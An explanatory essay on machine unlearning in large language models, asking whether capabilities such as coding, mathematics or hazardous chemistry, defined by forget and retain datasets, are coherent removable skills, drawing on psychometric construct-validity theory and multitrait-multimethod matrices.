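# What counts as a removable skill when capabilities are defined by datasets

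## Removing a capability by means of a dataset

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability while keeping the rest. Most recent work on it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models acquire chemistry, programming and their other abilities together, by learning to predict text from a very large corpus. A developer who does not want to release a model that can help with a nerve agent therefore has to remove that ability afterwards or stop it from forming. Either way, the developer must first define the ability. In practice researchers do this with a dataset, which consists of a collection of texts representing "hazardous chemistry" or "coding" and a test whose score should drop. A capability defined this way may be a single coherent ability of the model, or only whatever the chosen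 texts happen to have in common. Psychologists face the same doubt about their own tests and have methods for dealing with it.

### Matching a model that never saw the data

The term "unlearning" had a narrower meaning when the computer scientists Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced it in 2015. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and machine-learning researchers usually take that right to cover models trained on the data, though the legal question remains open. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that scrapping a whole model because one person among many thousands wants their records erased would be extreme. Retraining from scratch without those records would remove their influence but is very expensive, and unlearning began as a cheaper way to get the same result.

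Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write the goal out formally. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part of it that the model should lose, the *forget set*. What remains, $D \setminus F$, is the *retain set*. Training involves chance, since the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) start out random and the examples arrive in random order, so one dataset yields a spread of possible models. Write $\Theta_D$ for a model trained on $D$, and $\mathcal{L}(\cdot)$ for the probability distribution over the models that could result. Unlearning is exact if, for every $D$ and $F$,

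$$\mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)\big) = \mathcal{L}\big(\Theta_{D \setminus F}\big).$$

In words: nobody could tell, even by inspecting the weights, whether the model had forgotten $F$ or had never met it. Large models hardly ever reach that standard, so most work settles for an approximate version, in which some measure of distance between the two distributions stays below a tolerance. One popular choice, borrowed from the mathematics of privacy, requires for every set $R$ of possible models that

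$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model} \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained model} \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two models swapped. The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the harder the two are to tell apart. Other measures will do as well, provided that the comparison is always with the retrained model.

A model can meet this standard and still get most of the forget set right. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with shapes. Suppose the training data contain many circles and few stars, and the forget set consists of two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three examples still recognises the two circles, because it learned from the other circles, but it gets the star wrong. This is the correct outcome for someone who wanted their data out of the model, but not for someone who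 wanted the model to stop recognising circles.

### From examples to capabilities

More and more researchers want to use unlearning to remove capabilities. Bogen and colleagues counted 810 papers on unlearning up to early December 2024, over half of them from that year. Of the 790 posted since 2016, only 106 mentioned the European regulation or the "right to be forgotten" in their abstracts. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), prepared for a government summit in Seoul, traces unlearning to privacy and copyright, but also recommends it to help remove capabilities that could aid people in making explosives or biological weapons. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as making a system forget specific knowledge or behaviours, using a corpus of examples, without affecting its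 performance on unrelated tasks.

A person who asks a company to delete their records can point to the records, but no such list of examples exists for a model's ability to plan a cyberattack. The model may have put that ability together from textbooks, manuals and forum posts, most of them harmless. Researchers therefore work with samples of text. The forget set represents the *target capability*, the ability they mean to remove, and the retain set represents everything they want to keep. To check whether the capability has gone, they use a test, which is also only a proxy for it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, which presents a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous science, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) state openly that they aim to unlearn "an entire distribution" of hazardous knowledge from limited samples, without training on the test questions.

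Triantafillou and colleagues try to extend the retraining standard to this wider goal. Let $S^{\text{full}}$ be every example in the training data that captures some behaviour, and let the forget set $S$ be a representative part of it. A method succeeds if, given only $S$, it produces a model indistinguishable from one trained on $D \setminus S^{\text{full}}$. They acknowledge that this definition has limits. If $S$ is only a part of $S^{\text{full}}$, it does not identify a single behaviour, since the same examples could belong to several. Researchers who work on a large pretrained model seldom know what its training data contained, so the forget set may consist of text that the model never saw. Some general capabilities may also have no natural $S^{\text{full}}$. Their example is edge detection, which a vision system could learn from many different pictures, and they put such capabilities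 outside the definition's scope. Coding and mathematics seem, at first sight, more like edge detection than like circles.

### Three ways of removing

The most literal way to remove a capability is to delete part of the model. *Ablation* means switching off or deleting chosen neurons or weights to see which abilities suffer, and pruning makes the deletion permanent. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) run a model on a forget set and a retain set and record how strongly each neuron responds to each, typically by averaging the absolute size of its output. They divide each neuron's forget-set response by its retain-set response and delete the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest ratio. They repeat the measurements before each further deletion, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a deleted part. To remove coding, they used programs from GitHub,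 a site where programmers share code, as the forget set, and a general text collection with most of the code filtered out as the retain set. Their language models had at most about 7 billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards.

A second family of methods leaves the network whole and retrains its weights. The usual example is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced and which newer work such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses for comparison. RMU acts on activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers draw one random direction $\mathbf{u}$ at the start and keep it fixed. On forget text, training pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards $c\,\mathbf{u}$, a long vector in that arbitrary direction. On retain text, it holds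 them close to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. For each token $t$ the two penalties are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2,$$

and training minimises the average of the first plus $\alpha$ times the average of the second, where $\alpha$ sets how much preservation counts. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change. The later layers then receive a large, meaningless signal whenever the topic is hazardous, and can do little with it.

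Li and colleagues built their forget sets from biology papers and from GitHub passages related to cyberattacks. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also assembled retain sets of ordinary biology and computing, but RMU worked better without them, because training on text so similar to the forget sets tended to restore the knowledge being removed. With only Wikitext as the retain set, however, RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. They concede that Wikitext alone does not specify exactly where removal should stop.

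Developers can also act before the capability forms, by filtering the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to produce models that know biology but not medicine. An automatic classifier marked the medical text in a large web corpus, and new models trained on what was left. In one version whole documents went. In another only the marked tokens did: the model either read them without learning to predict them, or saw a blank marker in their place. Blanking out tokens worked far better. An ordinary model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained that way, against about one thirtieth for document filtering. Those largest models had just 1.8 billion parameters. (A related technique, selective gradient masking, steers what a model learns from marked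 data into weights that developers can delete later.)

Filtering comes closest to the original definition, since the resulting model was actually trained without the data. It also needs the most complete list of examples. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper on controlling capabilities, observes that filtering has to catch nearly every example that gives rise to a capability, whereas methods that retrain the weights often need only a few well-chosen ones.

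Whichever method they use, researchers must decide what to remove and what to keep. Li and colleagues treat the virology questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, as ordinary knowledge that the model should keep, so they count a lower score as damage. Rathi and Radford classify the same questions as medicine, which they want to remove, so they count a lower score as a success. Neither choice is a mistake, because the two teams have different targets.

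### What kind of thing the target is

How far a dataset can misrepresent its target depends on the kind of target. Bogen and colleagues distinguish three. *Observed information* appeared explicitly in the training data, such as a sentence giving Susan's phone number. *Latent information* can be derived from the training data but isn't stated there. For example, from one text in which Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another in which Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. *Higher-order concepts* are combinations of observed and latent information that show up as coherent abstractions, knowledge or skills. Their examples include Spiderman and mathematical reasoning.

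Retraining from scratch without the sentence that contains the phone number removes the number from the model. For a higher-order concept, somebody has to guess which texts taught it. The model keeps the concept if the guess is too narrow, while too wide a guess for Spiderman would mean throwing out comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. The same problem arises in chemistry. A high-school curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, but Bogen and colleagues think that deleting high-school chemistry to prevent this would probably go too far.

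They also say that they offer the third category for convenience, to match how researchers talk, and they don't distinguish a complicated piece of latent information from a higher-order concept. Their definition therefore assumes that "mathematical reasoning" is coherent. People can name a skill and gather texts for it even if no single thing in the model corresponds to it.

### The dispute over the word

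Yoon and colleagues think researchers should stop calling most of this unlearning. They would reserve the word for deleting a precisely specified set of training data, judged by comparison with a model retrained without that data. They would call the rest suppression, editing, refusal or obfuscation, and they class RMU as obfuscation. Their main reason is that the other goals depend on a policy. For example, the training data cannot determine whether a model that must forget how to help with bombs should withhold only step-by-step instructions or also the broader chemistry behind them. They also object to how success is measured, because most studies of the other goals only test whether the model stops answering chosen questions correctly. A model that refuses every question would pass that test, even though it resembles no retrained model.

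Yoon and colleagues' best example comes from mathematics. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's worked solutions without permission, and then has to make the model unlearn them. Blocking those problems is easy. But if the solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, that improvement is also an effect of the data, and a properly unlearned model has to lose it unless the remaining data would have taught the same skill. They call such an improvement a *derived capability*. Deleting data can therefore remove a capability, and how much is lost depends on what else was in the training data, not on how anyone defines mathematics.

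The case for the wider use of "unlearning" is mostly practical. "Making the model forget X" is ordinary English, and covers dangerous skills as easily as private records. Often the worry is that a model will reveal dangerous information, and a model that reliably withholds it is then good enough. Nearly everyone lacks the means to retrain a leading model to see what it would have been like without some of its data. The retrained model may also be the wrong target, because it will still have learned the recipe for a toxin if that recipe appears elsewhere in the data. Yoon and colleagues raise these objections themselves, and answer that a standard does not change because it is hard to reach, and that goals such as non-disclosure are worth pursuing under their own names. They would accept "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" as a compromise if each label came with its own guarantee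 and evidence.

Triantafillou and colleagues agree that there are two problems but use "unlearning" for the other one. They argue that training fits a model to particular examples, while learning means generalising beyond them. They therefore call undoing the effect of particular examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept, given a sample of it. This argument about terminology seems at least as good as the rival one, and it fits the way safety researchers already talk. But Yoon and colleagues are right that the wider sense has no standard of its own for judging success. $S^{\text{full}}$ provides one only where somebody can say which examples belong to the behaviour, and for a capability like coding it is unclear which examples do.

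### Removing "coding" with Python exercises

Suppose a team wants to remove a model's ability to code. It uses ten thousand Python coding exercises as the forget set and encyclopedia articles as the retain set. It then applies RMU, or prunes the model, until the model fails a test of new Python exercises. The score drops from 70 per cent to 3 per cent, and the model handles encyclopedia articles as well as before. The team announces that it has removed coding.

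Shell scripts, the short lists of commands with which administrators run a computer, are surely coding, but they look little like Python exercises, and the forget set contained none. A model that can still write pseudocode, which describes a program in half-English with no fixed grammar, leaves the user little to do except write it out in a programming language. Debugging, or finding the fault in a program that somebody else wrote, takes more reading than writing, so a model might lose the ability to write code and keep the ability to debug it, or the reverse. Hardly anyone would call formal logic coding, but if the logic score falls, the team has to decide whether that is *collateral damage*, the loss of an ability it meant to spare, or a sign that the removal has reached the reasoning on which programming depends.

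The team can't answer these questions from the Python exercises. The retraining standard doesn't help either, because the team would have to decide whether to leave out the software manuals, the algorithms textbooks and the logic lectures before it could build the comparison model. It could write a longer specification, with shell scripts in the forget set and logic in the retain set. That would define what the team wants to remove and keep, but it wouldn't show that the model has an ability with those boundaries. If it has none, the removal may well leave part of the target behind or remove something else as well.

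Pochinkov and Schoots acknowledge that their method can remove a capability only when it is "neatly captured by a dataset". What counts as coding changes even within their paper. In one experiment, the code they prune away includes Python, and in another they try to remove Python while keeping code in general. They also leave open whether pruning a model on code removes its knowledge of how programs work or only its ability to handle prompts in the format that code prompts usually take.

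## What it would mean for mathematics or coding to be one thing

The team that removed "coding" with Python exercises could have settled several of its questions if it had known whether a single ability underlies a model's Python, shell scripting and debugging. Nobody can observe such an ability directly, and researchers only have test scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children, but don't much care how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark.

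Psychologists call an attribute like this a *construct*. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that a tester postulates and assumes to show in people's test performance. Someone who has the attribute is expected to act in a given way, with some probability, in a given situation. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a test score as a measure of the construct. For Cronbach and Meehl, the issue arises whenever no outcome or set of questions is accepted as fully defining the attribute. A team that tests coding with its own Python exercises therefore needs to validate the score if by "coding" it also means writing shell scripts, but not if it means only success at those exercises.

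### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl hold that to make clear what something is, one must state the laws in which it occurs, which together form a *nomological network*. The laws can be rough and statistical, and they can link constructs to one another, but at least some must involve things that people can observe. Their example is a test that may or may not measure proneness to anxiety. Suppose its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and 0 is no linear relationship.) The test might still measure academic ambition. But suppose the scores also correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students' fraternity brothers find them, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career plans. Ambition would then look like a poor explanation,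 and anxiety would look like a good one if the theory of anxiety predicts this pattern. Even then, Cronbach and Meehl think that researchers only adopt a construct and never prove it correct.

The method works only among people who accept much the same network. If one psychologist means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. The two teams had the same kind of disagreement when one filed virology questions under "keep" and the other filed the same questions under "remove".

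The evidence can come from interventions as well as correlations. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Porteus, who found that patients who had undergone brain operations did worse on his maze test but no worse on conventional verbal tests. Porteus argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of planning. Ablation experiments on language models rely on the same reasoning.

Messick's later account, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on test scores. The consequences of using the test count as part of the evidence. Messick describes two main ways a test can go wrong. It may be too narrow, like a coding test without shell scripts (*construct underrepresentation*), or its scores may also depend on something the test isn't meant to measure (*construct-irrelevant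 variance*). For example, heavy reading demands make a test of subject knowledge too hard for poor readers, and a familiar passage makes a test too easy for candidates who already know it. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas arguably has no place in a measure of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", a broader goal that American mathematics teachers had adopted.

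Michael Kane, another theorist of educational testing, turned this into a procedure. The tester writes out every inference and assumption between the answers and the intended use of the score, and asks how plausible each one is. After a removal, the tester might infer from the model's failure on these questions that it would fail others like them, then that it lacks the ability, and finally that the company can release it, and each of these inferences needs its own evidence.

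In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a simpler criterion, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Researchers should therefore study how the attribute affects the answers rather than how it relates to other attributes. Borsboom uses a storm to show why correlation is not enough. The loudness of thunder correlates almost perfectly with the intensity of lightning, because both depend on the same electrical discharge and its distance, but measuring the thunder is not measuring the lightning. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden had already argued that statistical models with unobserved variables make sense only if those variables are real. They added that in the usual models the causal relation applies to differences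 between people, not to the individual person.

### Freiesleben's case for the network

The philosopher Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that research on language models should start from Cronbach and Meehl. Freiesleben's reason is that people who are told a model "reasons" expect it to have related abilities, as they would with a person. Anyone who uses the word therefore has to show that the tests justify it, and needs an account of what showing that requires.

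Freiesleben rejects the causal account because its requirements are too strong. A person's reasoning plausibly depends on biological and cognitive mechanisms. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning, and the burden of proof lies with whoever claims that it has one. Defenders could appeal to interpretability research, in which researchers try to trace a model's behaviour to its internal parts, but they have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Defenders could also concede that benchmarks measure no capabilities at all and reserve words like "reasoning" for humans. Freiesleben finds that too strict, since the words help people describe and predict what models do. Or they could identify a capability with the behaviour itself.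 But success on reasoning problems doesn't cause success on problems about other people's beliefs, so this would replace causal relations with statistical ones, of the kind that make up a network.

Critics complain that Messick and Kane's account of validity gives too little help because it involves so many considerations, including ethical ones, that it is hard to say where anyone establishes validity. They also complain that it leaves open what "reasoning" is. Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically rest on a network.

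A network defines reasoning by its relations to other abilities and to tasks, so researchers don't have to find it inside the model. Borsboom objected that relations single out few psychological terms, if any. For example, many things besides intelligence are associated with general knowledge. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks have been sparse because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas researchers can easily run more benchmarks on the same models.

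Freiesleben would build the network starting from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human cognitive abilities. It has narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would make a benchmark for each task, score reasoning as a weighted average of its task scores, and check whether the correlations across models match the map. They may well not, since some studies suggest that models can do very well at reasoning and very badly at working memory, although in people the two go together. A mismatch would mean that either the tests or the map is wrong, but researchers couldn't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, but accepts that a map of human abilities may not fit models.

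A defender of the causal account has a good answer when the aim is to remove a capability. Freiesleben values capability words as tools for describing and predicting behaviour, but a developer who wants to remove a capability has to change something inside the model, and nobody can delete a position in a network of correlations. The causal standard is also easier to meet in models than in people. Porteus depended on patients whom surgeons had already operated on, while a researcher can switch off any neuron in a model, repeat the tests and switch it back on. If such work keeps finding mechanisms for addition and none for mathematics, that suggests mathematics isn't one thing in the model. Adding more benchmarks doesn't fully answer Borsboom's objection either. As Kearns notes, model size predicts performance so strongly that scores on quite different tests tend to rise together. Many different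 constructs would fit a network in which almost everything correlates positively.

Messick's defenders would say that testing a model after a removal requires this breadth. The tester is usually deciding whether to release the model, and whether a low score justifies release is a question about use. Freiesleben allows that the network approach would benefit from the inferential one if attention shifts to the legal and ethical implications of benchmark scores. That shift has already happened for hazardous chemistry. The two accounts are also closer than the argument suggests, because Messick describes the intended consequences of testing as strands in the construct's network.

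The nomological network is rarely used even in psychology, where it originated. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Still, Freiesleben's proposal seems right for defining what "coding" covers and which scores ought to fall together. Whether one thing causes those scores can only be answered by experiments on the model's internals.

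### What a capability name can denote

"Coding" might name a single attribute that drives performance on every coding test. Methodologists call such a construct *reflective*, because the scores reflect it, and Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, call the scores its effect indicators. In the simplest version, the score $x_i$ on test $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i \eta + \varepsilon_i,$$

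where $\eta$ is the ability, the *loading* $\lambda_i$ is the strength with which the test depends on it, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affects the score. Removing coding would mean lowering $\eta$. Each score would then fall by $\lambda_i$ times that amount, whether or not the forget set contained anything like test $i$. This is what a team needs if it hopes to remove a whole capability from a limited sample of texts.

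The name may instead stand for a sum. Shortly after a birth, a doctor or midwife gives the baby 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour, and adds them up. The anaesthesiologist Virginia Apgar introduced this score in 1952, and *The Apgar paradox* (2018) calls it arguably the most common composite screening instrument in medicine. A low Apgar score doesn't make a baby breathe badly. The dependence runs the other way, from the signs to the score, and methodologists call such a construct *formative*:

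$$C = \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

There is no error term here because $C$ is just the weighted sum of its parts. Bollen and Bauldry distinguish this from a case in which the parts share a concept and cause a further variable. Removing a composite means lowering its parts, and lowering one part reduces the total without changing the others.

*Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* defends composites against critics who say they have no stable meaning and don't cohere, some of whom would give them up. It compares composites with adaptedness in evolutionary biology and argues that an aggregate built for a particular purpose is not defective if its meaning changes with the purpose or its parts don't cohere.

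Skills may also support one another without sharing a common cause. Practice with fractions helps a pupil with algebra, and algebra makes later work with fractions easier. Psychologists call this mutualism and use it to explain why test scores correlate. The effect of removing one such skill depends on whether the others still rely on it after training. Deleting fractions will damage a model's algebra if the model still uses fractions to do algebra, but the algebra can survive if fractions helped only during training.

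Finally, "coding" may be only a label for a dataset. Removing it then takes away whatever the chosen texts have in common, which could be a library, a layout or a way of phrasing requests. Cronbach and Meehl note that a plain list of tests involves no construct, but that anyone who summarises what the tests share is already guessing. In their example, a psychologist finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities go together, and concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. But a coloured-block puzzle with mimed instructions turns out to belong to the same group. A label can still be refined, as the concept of temperature was. People first judged temperature by touch, then found that a column of mercury gave more regular results, and eventually had a theory that explained why.

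To tell these possibilities apart, a team has to keep part of the capability out of the forget set. Suppose it removes coding using only Python exercises, then also tests shell scripts and debugging. If the scores have a common cause and the removal reached it, they should all fall, roughly in proportion to their loadings on it, which the team estimated beforehand. If coding is a composite of separate parts, only the Python score falls. If coding is a cluster, the skills that lean most on Python suffer most, and the dependence may be one-way. For example, a model that no longer understands loops will debug badly, but a model that can no longer debug may still write loops. If "coding" was just a label for the exercises, the model may still write Python when the request comes in another format.

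If the model can still write shell scripts after the removal, its coding skills could share a common cause, because the removal may have blocked certain answers and left that cause intact. If scores fall on every test, the removal may have damaged something that every test needs. Cronbach and Meehl observe that if pupils often misread the questions in a mathematics test, a low score doesn't necessarily mean they are weak at mathematics. The team therefore also needs tests with the same format and reading load but no code.

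### How benchmark makers describe their targets

Researchers who remove capabilities usually take their tests from published benchmarks, so it matters how clearly the makers of those benchmarks defined what they were measuring. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, to 2,189. A language model screened out those that clearly didn't qualify, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of these. The reviewers then answered a fixed set of questions about each article. Most articles had one main reviewer. On 46 articles that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are somewhat rough. The review also leaves out benchmarks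 that companies published outside conferences.

Of the articles, 78.2 per cent defined the phenomenon they were meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested, so only about two benchmarks in five have a widely agreed definition. The articles presented the phenomenon as a composite in 61.2 per cent of cases and as a single whole in 36.5 per cent. "Composite" is looser here than in the Apgar case, since it covers any broad ability with sub-abilities, whether or not something further unites them. Even so, most benchmark makers don't claim to measure one thing, and a team that uses such a benchmark to test a removal can't assume that its makers made that claim. Just over half of the articles (53.4 per cent) offered any evidence of construct validity. In 12.3 per cent, the questions came only from readily available datasets, and in another 27 per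 cent some of them did.

Bean and colleagues examine one benchmark, GSM8K, in detail. It consists of grade-school mathematics problems told as short stories. Its makers present it as a probe of informal reasoning and say that the difficulty comes from reading comprehension and logical reasoning together. The problems also require arithmetic, so the makers gave their own model a calculator, but they didn't make it part of the benchmark. Models did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because some had been trained on the originals. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions, and that its makers should have been clearer about how such questions relate to logical reasoning in general.

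They also recommend finding out how much of the difficulty comes from each skill. Cronbach and Meehl show how to set rough limits on each skill's share. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores does not come from creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, creativity tentatively accounts for at least 36 per cent. Creativity's true share therefore seems to lie between 36 and 84 per cent. The same calculation with a pure reading test would give a rough first estimate of how much of the variation in GSM8K scores comes from reading.

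### From arithmetic to hazardous chemistry

The evidence for a common cause is strongest for arithmetic, because researchers have traced how some models add numbers. That evidence covers only addition, and multiplication or percentages may not use the same machinery. A model may also have memorized small products, in which case it would answer $7 \times 8$ and $7{,}418 \times 8{,}263$ in different ways. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American competition that bans calculators and so uses easy numbers. Results on it wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers. To check that arithmetic had been removed, a team would have to test the model on long numbers, numbers written as words, and word problems.

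Olympiad mathematics looks more like a composite, but with a different formula from the Apgar score. A baby with poor colour can still get eight points. A contestant with a brilliant idea who slips in the algebra may get almost nothing. If a solution needs several parts and each works independently with probability $p_i$, the chance of solving the problem is their product:

$$P(\text{solved}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

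If a model has a 0.9 chance of getting each of four parts right, it solves about 66 per cent of the problems. If a removal lowers one of those chances to 0.1, the model solves only about 7 per cent. Olympiad mathematics would seem to have been removed, but three of the four parts are intact, and restoring the fourth would bring back the full performance.

Coding seems most likely to be a cluster of skills. Knowing what a loop does helps in nearly every programming language, while knowing the names of Python's libraries helps mainly in Python. Removing either kind of knowledge could produce the same low score on Python exercises, but removing the shared ideas should also make a model worse at shell scripts and pseudocode, which removing only the names should leave largely unaffected.

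Hazardous chemistry differs from the other three because "hazardous" classifies knowledge by what somebody could do with it. Some nerve agents are chemically close to common insecticides, and there is no obvious reason why a model that learned about both from the same textbooks should store them apart. Within hazardous chemistry, making a compound, obtaining the ingredients and keeping the product from decomposing require quite different knowledge. What counts as hazardous can also change while the model stays the same. If a chemist discovered that an obscure solvent makes a weapon easier to produce, knowledge about that solvent would become hazardous. So there is no guarantee that performance on hazardous chemistry has a single cause. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests does have to distinguish them from harmless ones, and may well have some internal signal for danger. But recognising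 a dangerous question is different from knowing the chemistry that answers it, so removing only that signal would leave the chemistry in place.

A developer can reply that hazardous chemistry doesn't need to be one thing. Midwives find the Apgar score useful without believing that it measures a single property of the baby, and a company that wants to keep people from making weapons has an equally clear use for an aggregate score in hazardous chemistry. The product formula even helps the developer's case, because if a weapon requires every one of several steps, and the user can't get help with one of them elsewhere, removing the model's ability to help with that step may be enough.

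This reply is sound, but it drops an assumption that removal by dataset relies on. Weakening some parts of a composite doesn't affect the parts that the forget set missed. The hope of unlearning an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge from limited samples therefore depends on the skills having a common cause, or at least forming a cluster in which they depend on one another. Without either, the developer has to list the parts, decide which ones matter and test each separately, because the average score over all the questions could fall a long way while the model still answers every question about one essential step.

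## Do tests of the same capability agree, and do tests of different ones differ?

If all coding tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the others. If mathematics is a different ability, coding tests should also agree with one another more closely than they agree with mathematics tests. Psychologists call the first pattern *convergent validity* and the second *discriminant validity*. Checking for them requires only the scores of many models on many tests. Several benchmarks, including MATH, FrontierMath and AIME, are supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, and Kearns argues that their scores must converge to some degree before anyone can take them to measure the same thing.

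### A matrix for mathematics and coding

Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced the standard way to check both in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treat every test as a combination of a trait, which the test is meant to measure, and a method, which is the form the test takes. A multiple-choice coding test, for example, requires skill at coding, but also skill at ruling out bad options. Differences in scores that come from the method are called *method variance*. Nobody can separate the effects of trait and method with a single test. Campbell and Fiske therefore require at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods, and put the correlations between all the tests in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

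Suppose a team gives many models four tests, one multiple-choice and one free-response in each of mathematics and coding. The correlations here for the six pairs of tests are invented.

| | Mathematics, multiple choice | Coding, multiple choice | Mathematics, free response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding, multiple choice** | 0.78 | | |
| **Mathematics, free response** | 0.70 | 0.48 | |
| **Coding, free response** | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

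To test convergence, the team looks at pairs of tests that measure the same ability in different formats. The two mathematics tests correlate at 0.70 and the two coding tests at 0.66, both well above zero. To test discrimination, the team compares these figures with the correlations for pairs that share neither ability nor format, which are 0.50 and 0.48. The same-ability correlations are clearly higher, so the tests meet this requirement too. Campbell and Fiske call it almost too obvious to state, but add that published tests often fail it.

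A stricter requirement is that two tests of one ability should agree more than tests of different abilities that share a format. The matrix fails this requirement, because mathematics and coding correlate at 0.78 when both tests are multiple choice. The same mathematics test correlates at only 0.50 with a free-response coding test. If the tests are equally reliable, the gap of 0.28 is a sign of method variance. Depending on the format of the coding test, a team could therefore conclude that mathematics and coding are nearly the same ability or quite distinct.

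Campbell and Fiske also want the abilities to relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used to measure them. Checking this requires at least three abilities.

One of their real examples has the same layout as the invented one. People answered questions about mechanical and electrical facts, in words and in pictures. Scores on the same subject in different formats correlated at 0.61 and 0.51. Scores on different subjects in the same format correlated at 0.63 and 0.64, and pairs that differed in both subject and format still correlated at 0.49 and 0.45. The psychologist Vernon estimated that 61 per cent of the systematic variation was common to all four tests, 21 to 22 per cent came from the format, and 11 or 12 per cent came from the subject. Campbell and Fiske decline to interpret the large common part. It could be real competence picked up in industrial workshops, or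 it could arise because all the tests used multiple choice and the same answer sheets.

A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with tests of other abilities. In the 1930s, one test of "social intelligence" included subtests of memory for names and faces and of sense of humour. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and their correlations with subtests of mental alertness were generally higher. The scores therefore gave no sign that social intelligence was separate from general intelligence.

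When two tests of one trait don't agree, Campbell and Fiske suggest that neither test measures the trait, that only one does, or that the trait "is not a functional unity". A team planning to remove the trait from a model would want to know which explanation is correct. Showing that tests of different traits differ is harder than showing that tests of the same trait agree, because a test can be shown to differ only from the tests it has been compared with. Unreliable tests also lower every correlation. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so a correlation of 0.50 between tests that each have a reliability of 0.70 becomes about 0.71.

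What counts as method depends on the purpose. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that researchers should often treat both sides of the matrix as meaningful, rather than dismissing one as noise. If a developer is worried about users asking a chatbot for working malware, the ability to write a long program from scratch is part of the danger, so the effect of the "free response" format is not a nuisance to average away.

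### Fifty-six benchmarks

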